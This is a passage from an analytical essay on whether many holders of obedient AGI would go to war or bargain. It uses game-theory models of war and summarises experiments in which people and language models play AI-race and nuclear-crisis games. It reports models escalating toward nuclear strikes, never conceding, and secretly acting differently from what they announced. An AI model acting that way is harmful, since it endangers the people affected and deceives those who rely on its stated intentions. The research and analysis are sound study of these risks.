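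The way a winner would use its resources is a poor guide to how much it would risk to get them. Suppose a holder gives nine tenths of the weight in its values to wants whose satisfaction levels off according to the formula for u, and one tenth to a want whose satisfaction never does. If this holder owned everything, it would devote about 91 per cent to the second kind of want, much as Forethought expects. But getting 1 per cent peacefully would satisfy most of the first kind, so the holder would fight only if its chance of winning were above 83 per cent. If both kinds had equal weight, the threshold would be 47 per cent. Abundance can therefore make holders peaceful even if they would devote nearly all of a conquered universe to wants that never level off.

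### What holders could trade

Two holders who want different things can often each get nearly all they want. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority. Holders could also trade if they differ in which places they value, how long they are willing to wait, or how much risk they accept.

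Trade is harder when each holder values resources in proportion to their quantity and wants them put to one specific use. Sometimes one use can satisfy two holders, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise, but Forethought expects such overlaps to be rare when each side wants the best possible use by its own standard. Similar values can leave less room for a deal than different ones. Two people who care most about worshipping different gods have little to offer each other, while either could easily trade with someone who cares about the environment.

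A later essay, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, is more optimistic about these holders. In its example, a million people each spend everything on simulations of themselves. They all also value a good called "consensium" wherever it exists, though a thousand times less than the simulations. If all agree to spend everything on consensium, each gets a million times as much of something a thousand times less valuable, and so is a thousand times better off.

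A hundred holders would lose from that deal, since they would get only a hundred times as much. They would gain if the shared good were worth more than 1 per cent as much as each holder's favourite use. At 10 per cent, the deal would make each of them ten times better off, and the chance of victory needed to justify a war would rise from 1 to 10 per cent. With such a good available, adding more holders would not lower that required chance, because everyone benefits from the whole supply. However, each holder would prefer the others to provide the good.

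Having many holders also widens the range of values represented. Forethought raises the concern that if only a few people have power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best values. This is a reason to want more holders, whereas Herd gives reasons to want fewer.

Bargaining can also destroy value. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Forethought warns that, on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of what trade achieves.

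### Does a holder with an AGI need anyone else?

People cooperate partly because none of us can do much alone. Herd argues that AGI removes this limit. A system that can copy itself, control robots and build factories that build more factories can grow without allies, so its holder loses little by destroying potential ones. He grants that such a system would still gain something from cooperation, but far less than people do. A reader replied that we underrate cooperation because it is all around us, and that greater intelligence has so far come with more cooperation. That record may be misleading because the arrangements we see are the ones that lasted. Others ended, as when most of Guam's forest bird species disappeared from the island.

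A holder that can make everything may still have reason to trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, provided their relative costs differ. A holder with many chips and little energy could trade with one in the opposite position. But if a hundred holders ran copies of the same model in similar factories, their relative costs would be similar, and they would have much less to trade.

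Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, show how much could depend on this. In their model, a country can attack together with its allies, and the target's remaining allies defend it. A network of alliances is stable if it meets three conditions:

- No group can defeat any country.
- No two countries could defeat someone by forming a new alliance.
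- No country can drop an alliance and remain safe, because alliances cost something to maintain.

With three or more countries, no network that contains any alliances meets all three conditions. Take five countries in a ring, each allied with its two neighbours. If countries 3 and 5 form a new alliance, 3 is allied with 2, 4 and 5 and can lead them all against country 1, even though 2 and 5 are also 1's allies. Country 1 is safe from this only if it can hold off all four alone, but then it doesn't need its allies and will drop them. The result holds for any distribution of strength and any military technology, including nuclear weapons.

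The only possible exception is a world without alliances, which is stable if the weakest country can withstand the two strongest together. For equal AGI holders, defence would have to be at least twice as effective as attack. This is much easier than withstanding ninety-nine attackers at once, but only because countries in Jackson and Nei's model can add just one alliance at a time. A large group of AGI holders might be able to form a coalition within hours.

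Trade makes stable alliances possible by giving countries a reason to keep allies they don't need for defence and by making them reluctant to attack their partners. If each of many equal countries does best with ten trading partners, and the spoils of conquering one are worth at most twice the trade with a partner, a stable network requires defence to be only about 1.22 times as effective as attack. If trade brings no benefit, the model has no stable alliances. If Herd is right that an AGI holder has little need for partners, alliances among a hundred holders would keep breaking up and re-forming.

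In a variant of the model, all members of an attacking group must be allied with one another. If attack has the advantage, stable alliances can then exist without trade when there are enough countries. When attack is easy, each country has a reason to keep its allies, and it can spread them over separate groups so that no one group is strong enough to defeat it and its other allies. Attackers' advantage and large numbers, both of which worry Herd, would then make peace possible. But Jackson and Nei find that few historical wars fit this pattern.

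The historical record is compatible with Jackson and Nei's main result. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003, and the chance of an alliance lasting another five years rose from 70 to 95 per cent. From 1960 to 2000, wars per pair of countries were less than a tenth as frequent as from 1820 to 1959, while trade expanded enormously. They warn that this does not prove cause and effect, because incomes, democracy and military technology changed too. Trade was also high just before the First World War, with exports at 11.9 per cent of world output in 1913.

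Martin, Mayer and Thoenig studied the years 1950 to 2000 and found that more trade between two countries went with fewer military disputes between them, but more trade with the rest of the world went with a higher risk of war between the two. A country with many other suppliers is hurt less by losing one, which matters particularly in a large group of AGI holders. A holder that destroyed its only trading partner would lose all its trade, but one that traded equally with ninety-nine partners would lose about 1 per cent by destroying one of them.

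## If fighting wastes value, why might the holders fail to strike a bargain?

A war between AGI holders would destroy data centres, factories and people that even the winner would rather have kept. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, the reader who answered Herd concluded that a hundred holders would "immediately organize a merger", pooling their systems to satisfy everyone's wants as far as possible. The holders could agree in advance to whatever result a war might produce and avoid the damage. But states have always had this reason to avoid war, and they have often fought anyway.

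### A deal that both sides prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved that such a deal exists under fairly mild assumptions. Suppose A and B quarrel over something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If x is A's share in a peaceful division, both sides prefer peace when

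p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Or they can each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

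The proof needs three assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither seeks risk, so each is at least as happy with half the prize as with an even chance of all or nothing. And the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like.

Herd replied to the merger idea that war's waste is short-term. In Fearon's formula, this means that c_A and c_B are tiny compared with the prize. If a war destroys a few years of growth and the prize is the rest of history, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war becomes very narrow, but it doesn't disappear. Even a holder who cares only about the very long run would gain something from a deal.

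Fearon gives three reasons why rational rivals might still fail to strike a bargain: they keep secrets, they can't commit to keeping a promise, or they can't divide the prize.

### Secrets and indivisible prizes

In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much his own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had, but Japan could not correct Russia's overconfidence, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

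A holder whose AGI has found a way into a rival's computers can't prove it without giving the rival a chance to repair the flaw. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's reasons why bargaining fails to superintelligence, points out that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it.

A side that doesn't know how strong its rival is may find it worthwhile to risk war. Suppose that in the $100 example one side doesn't know whether its rival's chance of winning is 50 or 80 per cent. A weak rival would accept $30, but a strong one would demand $60. Offering $60 always avoids war and leaves $40. Offering $30 leaves $70 if the rival is weak, but leads to war if the rival is strong, which leaves the side making the offer with 0.2 × $100 − $20 = $0. If the rival has a one-in-four chance of being strong, the lower offer is worth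 $52.50 on average. That is more than $40, so the side making the offer accepts a one-in-four risk of war. A strong rival cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

The hundred AGIs in the thought experiment know one another's strength almost exactly, which would remove most of this problem.

Fearon himself doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. Rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the obstacle in such cases is that one side might break its promise. Two sides who can't split a prize could award it by a lottery with the same odds as a war. Both would gain by not fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize. AGI holders could likewise draw lots for the right to build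 the strongest system. If a hundred holders were equally strong, each would have a 1 per cent chance of winning, as in a war, but the ninety-nine losers would then have to let the winner build a system that gave it the power to do what it liked with them.

### When one side is about to pull ahead

A commitment problem occurs when a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it. The following example uses Powell's method with simple numbers.

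Two sides share a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. Both value a benefit next period at 0.9 times the same benefit today, so the whole flow is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If they fight a war, the winner takes the whole flow, and each side loses 0.05 per period, or 0.5 in total. At present each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to each side. They could instead split the flow equally forever and get 5 each.

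Now suppose one side will be stronger from the next period on. It can offer the declining side everything in the current period, but it can't credibly promise to accept less after that than it could get by fighting. The table shows the most the declining side can get from peace if its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 40 per cent or to 10 per cent.

| | Falls to 40% | Falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
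| War next period, to the rising side | 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 |
| What this leaves the declining side | 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 | 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 |
| Its value today | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 |
| With the whole current flow added | 5.05 | 2.35 |
| War now, to the declining side | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The declining side can accept a deal if its chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, but if it falls to 10 per cent, that side attacks at once, even though both sides would have preferred the equal split. The threshold is about 34 per cent.

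Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the value a war would waste. Here a war wastes 1 point, half from each side. The rising side's prospects in war improve by 0.9 × 8.5 − 4.5 = 3.15 points in the second column, which is more than the war would waste, but by only 0.45 in the first.

These calculations assume that the rising side concedes as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's version, the rising side sets the terms, and once it is stronger it leaves its rival only just enough to prevent a war. At 40 per cent, this is 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5, so peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to the declining side, which attacks here too. Fearon stresses that such a state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects to be attacked later.

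Neither side hides anything in this example. Knowing each other's strength exactly would only let the declining holder foresee the shift, even though that knowledge was supposed to keep a hundred AGIs at peace.

### How self-improvement speeds up the shift

Suppose that a holder's chance of victory is its share of the two systems' combined ability. If the leader is 10 per cent ahead, the follower has a 48 per cent chance. That chance stays the same if the feedback from improvement is only strong enough for exponential growth. With the stronger feedback that turned a 10 per cent lead into an elevenfold one in the earlier growth example, the follower's chance falls to 8 per cent.

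Whether a bargain is possible depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. Suppose the declining side's fall from 50 to 10 per cent takes four equal steps, one per period. The rising side can then hand over the whole flow for four periods, which raises the most its rival can get from peace from 2.35 to 4.42, still just short of the 4.5 from fighting. With five steps, the figure is about 4.95, and a deal is possible. A side that rises slowly has time to pay its rival for the strength it is gaining. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, where a system goes from AGI to superintelligence in 164 days, a holder would have less than half a year's income to pay with.

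Patience makes war more likely if the damage from war is temporary. If each side values the next period at 0.99 of this one and loses 0.5 once from a war, the flow is worth 100, and the declining side fights if its chance of winning would fall below about 48 per cent, instead of 34. Holders who care about the distant future, as Herd expects some to, would go to war over a much smaller shift in power.

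An advantage in striking first works in a similar way, because a holder who chooses to talk gives its rival the opportunity to strike. Say that attacking raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and a war destroys a fraction d of everything. Powell finds that no peaceful division is safe if

2f(1 − d) > d

If a war destroys a tenth of everything, a first-strike advantage f of about 6 percentage points is enough to rule out a peaceful bargain. If it destroys half, even certain victory for the attacker would not be enough. Fearon adds that "attack has the advantage" can also mean that new weapons only make results more extreme, so that total victory and total defeat both become more likely. In that case, cautious states may be less willing to fight.

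Peace can also break down without any shift in power, because staying armed is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever it would destroy less than the two together spend on defence. If two such holders each spent 12 per cent of their resources on defence, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 10 per cent of everything.

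Scholars disagree about how often fear of decline has caused wars. A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders did fear Russia's growing army in 1914, but he thinks this fear only made them more willing to risk war, and that the war had other causes too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A rival that believed this would have a strong motive to attack early. But Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. The commitment problem arises only if the declining side notices the shift in power in time to act and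 believes it is real.

### Giving away strength

A preventive war also hurts the rising side. In the worked case it gets 4.5, the same as its rival. If it slowed its improvement so that its rival's chance fell only to 40 per cent, it could satisfy the rival with 4.5 and keep as much as 5.5. Fearon notes that the great powers of earlier centuries sometimes did this. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, so they had less reason to attack it.

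An AGI holder could share its discoveries, or let a rival keep some of its chips. Shares in the company that owns the AGI would be less useful, because they are a promise of future income that the holder can break once it is strong enough. They therefore cannot increase the 2.35 available under peace. Shared ownership prevents a war only if it changes who would win one, for example because the chips are on the rival's territory or won't run without a key that the rival holds.

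*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince others that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI against them. The paper concludes that this would be hard if rivals are confident both that the advantage is coming and that America would use it, but more feasible if they are unsure. The worked case supports this. If the declining side expects its chance of winning either to fall to 10 per cent or to stay at 50, peace is worth up to 2.35 to it in the first case and up to 5.95 in the second. It will wait as long as the probability of the fall is below about 40 per cent, so reassurance can prevent an attack without being complete.

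### Could AGIs make promises that people can't?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders mean to keep their treaties. That would help where secrets prevent a bargain, but it would not solve the worked example, in which the rising side may be sincere today and still take more next period.

Computer programs, however, can show one another how they will behave. In the 1980s McAfee and Howard independently studied a prisoner's dilemma played by programs that can read each other's code, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Their solution was a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If both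 players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium, which is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player can gain by submitting a different one. It allows players to cooperate even if they play the game only once.

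The identical-program rule is fragile, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. If one programmer adds a comment that does nothing, the programs no longer match and both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces matching with mathematical proof. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem to wait for each other for ever, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows step by step why they don't:

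1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
2. Both programs can establish this from the code. In other words, they can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that any formal system that can prove this sentence can also prove P itself.
4. So each program finds a proof of P, and both cooperate.

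Nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its system of proof is sound.

Another approach is for each program to simulate the other to see what it does. To prevent endless simulation, each program has a small probability ε (epsilon) of cooperating without checking. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) warns that the number of simulations can grow without limit when there are more than two players. With three, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With a hundred, by the same reasoning, it starts 99(1 − ε), and the total stays finite on average only if ε is above 98/99. Each program would then have to cooperate without checking about 99 per cent of the time, which would make it very easy to exploit. A shared source of random numbers could help by letting all the programs stop checking at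 the same depth.

Herd rejected source code as a solution for AGIs built from neural networks. Proofs about FairBot concern a few lines of code, whereas a large model consists of trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what they do together. He also expects predictions to become too entangled to work out when each system's behaviour depends on its predictions about the others. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores a less demanding basis for cooperation, which is how similar two systems are. This might suit holders who run copies of the same model.

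Inspection also carries a risk that these games leave out, because a rival who can understand a system well enough to trust it can probably find ways to attack it.

Obedient AGI also makes it hard for holders to make binding promises. In a program game, the program that the others read is the one that plays, but a holder can show its rivals a cooperative AGI and later give it new orders, or keep a second copy somewhere else. To make a binding promise, the holder would have to give up the power to change the system's orders. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* proposes something of this kind, a superintelligence that would itself refuse to help its country disempower others. That would be a strong safeguard, but the system would no longer be fully obedient, and the people who run AGI projects might not want it. A more modest arrangement would put a small, readable program in control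 of something every holder needs, such as the power supply to its chips.

### Merging into one successor

Herd asked how anyone could know that a later version of a system would keep an earlier version's bargain. The reader who proposed the merger answered that systems able to rewrite themselves could settle "who to be, how to live, from now on" in a single decision. Holders could have their AGIs jointly build a successor that pursued an agreed mixture of their goals, then hand it their weapons and chips. A successor that really wanted to carry out the agreement would have no motive to break it.

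The handover itself would be dangerous, because any holder who gave up its chips before the others did would be weaker in the meantime, as in the worked case. Fearon found that such concessions need not cause war if each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell shows that sudden jumps can cause war. If the side giving way sets the terms and a war would destroy a tenth of everything, a jump of about 11 percentage points in the chance of victory can be enough. If the side making demands sets the terms, any jump can start a war between patient rivals. Holders could transfer chips a few at a time, but a rival would get a copy of an AGI's weights all at once.

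Even a perfectly enforced bargain could be terrible for the weaker side. It would avoid the damage of a war but might leave that side with little more than the war would have. If one holder has a 99 per cent chance of defeating another in a war that would cost it half a per cent of the prize, Fearon's formula requires that it receive at least 98.5 per cent, so the weaker side can get at most 1.5 per cent. Herd worried that a deal proportional to power could mean that everyone except the first actor dies. The other reader conceded that there would be little to negotiate if nuclear weapons turned out to give little bargaining power and one holder got a decisive technology first.

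### A hundred signatures

Fearon's proof covers two sides. With three or more, some can join forces, and there may be no division that satisfies every possible alliance. Suppose that three equal holders share 100, and any two can take everything from the third in a war that destroys 10. Two allies could then get 90 by fighting, so to prevent war, every pair must already have at least 90 between them. The three pairs' shares would have to add up to at least 270. That sum counts each holder twice, so the holders would need at least 135 in total, and they have only 100. Any division therefore leaves some pair with a reason to attack. An equal split would be safe only if the war destroyed at least a third of everything. Among a hundred equal holders, where any fifty-one could defeat the rest, it would have to destroy at least 49 per cent.

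*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses a way to divide value among many players, extending Kalai and Kalai's method for two. It considers every way of splitting the players into two opposed camps, with each camp trying to maximise its own total payoff minus the other's. A hundred holders can be split in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, so in practice their AGIs would have to estimate the result. The method also rewards the ability to do harm. A holder with a new weapon could claim a larger share without using it, which gives every holder another reason to improve its systems before the talks begin.

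A merger that requires everyone's consent is also easy to block. If each of a hundred holders would sign with 99 per cent probability, independently of the others, they would all sign only 37 per cent of the time. Each holder also knows that the deal can't go ahead without its consent, so each may demand far more than a hundredth of the gains. In the extreme case, a holder that wants the opposite of what the rest want will reject every proposal they like.

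The ninety-nine could go ahead without such a holder if it were too weak to hurt them. But if attack is as easy as Herd expects, a holder they left out could do them enormous damage, so even a very small one would have something close to a veto. They could pay it not to cause trouble, but others might then see that they too could get paid for being difficult.

Holders would have to revise any deal based on their relative strength whenever that strength changed. If each holder made one major advance a year, two holders would have to revise their deal twice a year, and a hundred would have to do so about twice a week.

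## What do experiments with people and AI agents show?

In the formal models, holders work out their best choice and then make it. Real people, and AI systems that advise them or act for them, might be more cautious or more reckless than that. Researchers have tested how both people and language models behave in simplified races and crises.

### A race for a hundred points

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company racing a rival to technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round the two players chose at the same moment between safe and unsafe development, under these rules:

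- Safe development moves a company one step forward, and unsafe development moves it one and a half.
- Each round pays both players 1 point if both are safe and 2 points if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it has a 20 per cent chance of ending.
- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie share the prize.
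- A winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The table shows what a player can expect, in points, if both players make the same choice in every round of an average race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
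| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, both players do slightly better by racing than by holding back. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt.

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and unsafe choices to depend on a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-toss gambles. Neither prediction held. After the first round, people in both groups chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time.

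The figure was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. But 69 per cent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, and the difference was not significant once the analysis allowed for nationality and other personal traits.

The rules may explain part of this. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything but raises a player's expected total from 59 points to about 99. With a maximum of 60 per cent, it raises the total to about 103. The two groups that the researchers had planned to compare therefore had almost the same incentive to make one unsafe choice. Most people made several, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

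### What went with unsafe choices

When both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The results of such an exploratory analysis deserve less confidence than those of a test chosen in advance. When there is no real effect, a test still passes the usual threshold of significance one time in twenty, so a researcher who looks at many possible patterns will probably find some that are due to chance.

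The main results come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe choice. A positive coefficient means higher odds. These are the figures from the fullest version:

| Circumstance | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step the player is ahead, if both had just played safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
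| Change in the effect of each step ahead, if the player had just played unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |
| The player chose unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after seeing the rival do so. This kind of reaction is an assumption in Richardson's equations, and it appeared in every version of the regression. It was weaker in the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, with a coefficient of 0.282 and a p-value of 0.057.

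The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. When both players had just played safe, being a step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But when a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, players who were ahead took more risks (the two coefficients for race position add up to +0.17). Falling behind has a significant effect in only one of the four versions of the regression that include race position.

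The regression also cannot establish causes, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far, and unsafe choices themselves put a player ahead.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race and extended it to groups of three, four and five. For the larger groups, they used two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself, and ran ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development, with the range across the three risk levels in brackets.

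| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (separate runs) | 14% (12–15) | 55% (50–58) |
| 3 | 16.2% (13–18) | 83.7% (82–84) |
| 4 | 26.8% (21–30) | 87.0% (84–89) |
| 5 | 21.9% (20–24) | 84.0% (80–87) |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew from three to five players. GPT-5.4-nano took many more risks with three players than with two, but the payoffs and instruction length also changed, and Pham and colleagues did not design the two-player runs for this comparison.

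Players who tie share the prize, so breaking a tie is worth more in a larger group. If five players always play safe, each can expect about 18 points. One of them could raise that to about 90 with a single unsafe choice, even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. The same choice gains a player about 71 points in a group of five and 40 in a group of two. A player who calculated well would therefore have had more reason to make an unsafe choice in a larger group, but the models' choices did not follow that incentive.

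They may not have calculated well. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and made no mistakes reading off the payoff for a single round. But it got only 22 per cent of questions right when it had to update the state of the race, and 17 per cent when it had to work out an expected payoff. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. When the researchers called the two options P and Q, retelling the game as a different story changed its choices if P was the safe option, but not if Q was. Nobody gave this test to the models in the table, so it is unclear how far their choices reflect an understanding of the race.

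In the two-player race, the models differed far more from one another than the groups of people did. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and was 56 per cent for people. Each model also tended to play the same way from game to game. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. If a hundred holders left such decisions to copies of one model, they might behave much more alike than a hundred people would. In a stag hunt, that similarity could lead them all to hold back or all to start.

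Instructions had the largest effect. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt describing how much the company's executive liked risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, taste for risk had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). If AGIs follow orders as Herd expects, a model's default behavior in an experiment may poorly predict what it would do for a particular holder.

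### Language models in command of armed states

Races of this kind leave out weapons. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) included them in an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which had language models run eight fictional countries for fourteen turns. Each simulation used one of five models from 2023 for all eight countries. On each turn, a country could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks and disarmament to a nuclear strike, and could send messages to the others. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three situations, one of which began without conflict.

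Military capacity rose steadily with every model in every situation, even though countries could disarm and doing so improved their political stability. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time. In one run, GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had just acquired nuclear weapons. One motive in its written reasoning was the need to "neutralize their nuclear threat". A declining side in Powell's model might attack for a similar reason.

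The rise in arms could reflect a security dilemma, but it could also come from a model that buys weapons regardless of what its neighbours do. Rivera and colleagues also gave some of the countries the goal of overturning the existing order, so even the peaceful scenario contained conflicting aims. All five models are long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with one rival. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The thirty possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

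At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When one side took a nuclear step, from an alert upwards, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war.

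GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had deadlines. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won three quarters of the games. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and were unprepared. A holder of AGI would be in a similar position if it expected a rival to have superintelligence by a certain date and had to act before then or not at all. However, Payne wrote the deadlines into particular crisis stories, so the stories may have caused some of the difference.

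The rules also contributed heavily to the escalation. Each side could gain territory only at the other's expense, and the side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead in territory won the game, however badly the fighting had damaged both sides' forces. Fearon's argument for a peaceful bargain depends on war destroying something that both sides value, and the scoring gave that loss little weight. It is therefore not very surprising that the models made no concessions. Payne thinks 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the results.

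### Human teams in a longer race

A game called Intelligence Rising comes closer to the situation Herd describes. Its players represent governments and companies trying to develop AI capable of transforming the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, most with eight to twelve players.

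The players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. On each turn, a team divides its research effort among branches of AI and takes up to two other actions of any kind, which it may keep secret. A facilitator decides the outcome. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and under some conditions everybody loses.

According to the facilitators, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so no single team dominated. Companies usually raced one another, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it in private. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in most games. As the race went on, companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good endings almost always required cooperation, which teams found difficult. They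 usually cooperated only when a government took over its companies or partnered with them, and even then deception was common.

These results match much of Herd's argument, including the idea that some holders who can't catch up with a rival will prefer to disrupt it. But the evidence is weak. Three people helped design the game, ran it, decided the outcome of each move and wrote up what they remembered. Only 17 of the 43 games had written records. The three acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to do so, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI risk is common. Players who have read that races end in war may act that out in the game. The game is also mainly a teaching tool, and the list of recurring events does not include how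 often each one happened.

### The distance to a hundred holders

The largest of these experiments had eight independent actors, and none varied only the number of actors. They therefore cannot settle economists' disagreement over whether having more competitors makes each one more or less careful.

The experiments also leave out self-improvement. In the races of Fernández Domingos and Han and of Pham and colleagues, an unsafe choice moves a player the same extra half step in the first round as in the last. If AI greatly sped up AI research, an early lead would grow, so a shortcut at the start could be worth far more than one near the end. The prize is also fixed at 100 points, whereas part of the case for cooperation is that AGI could make the total enormously larger. Players can also lose only a few pounds.

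Most importantly, a setback in those two races ruins the winner but harms no one else. Extra players therefore can't widen the prisoner's dilemma as they do in Conitzer's game, where each player who starts endangers everyone.

If the risk were shared, people might be more careful because they did not want to ruin others, or less careful because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway. Researchers could test this with a small change to the rules, so that a winner's setback could wipe out every player's earnings, in groups of two, five and twenty.

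## What could slow the race when there are many holders?

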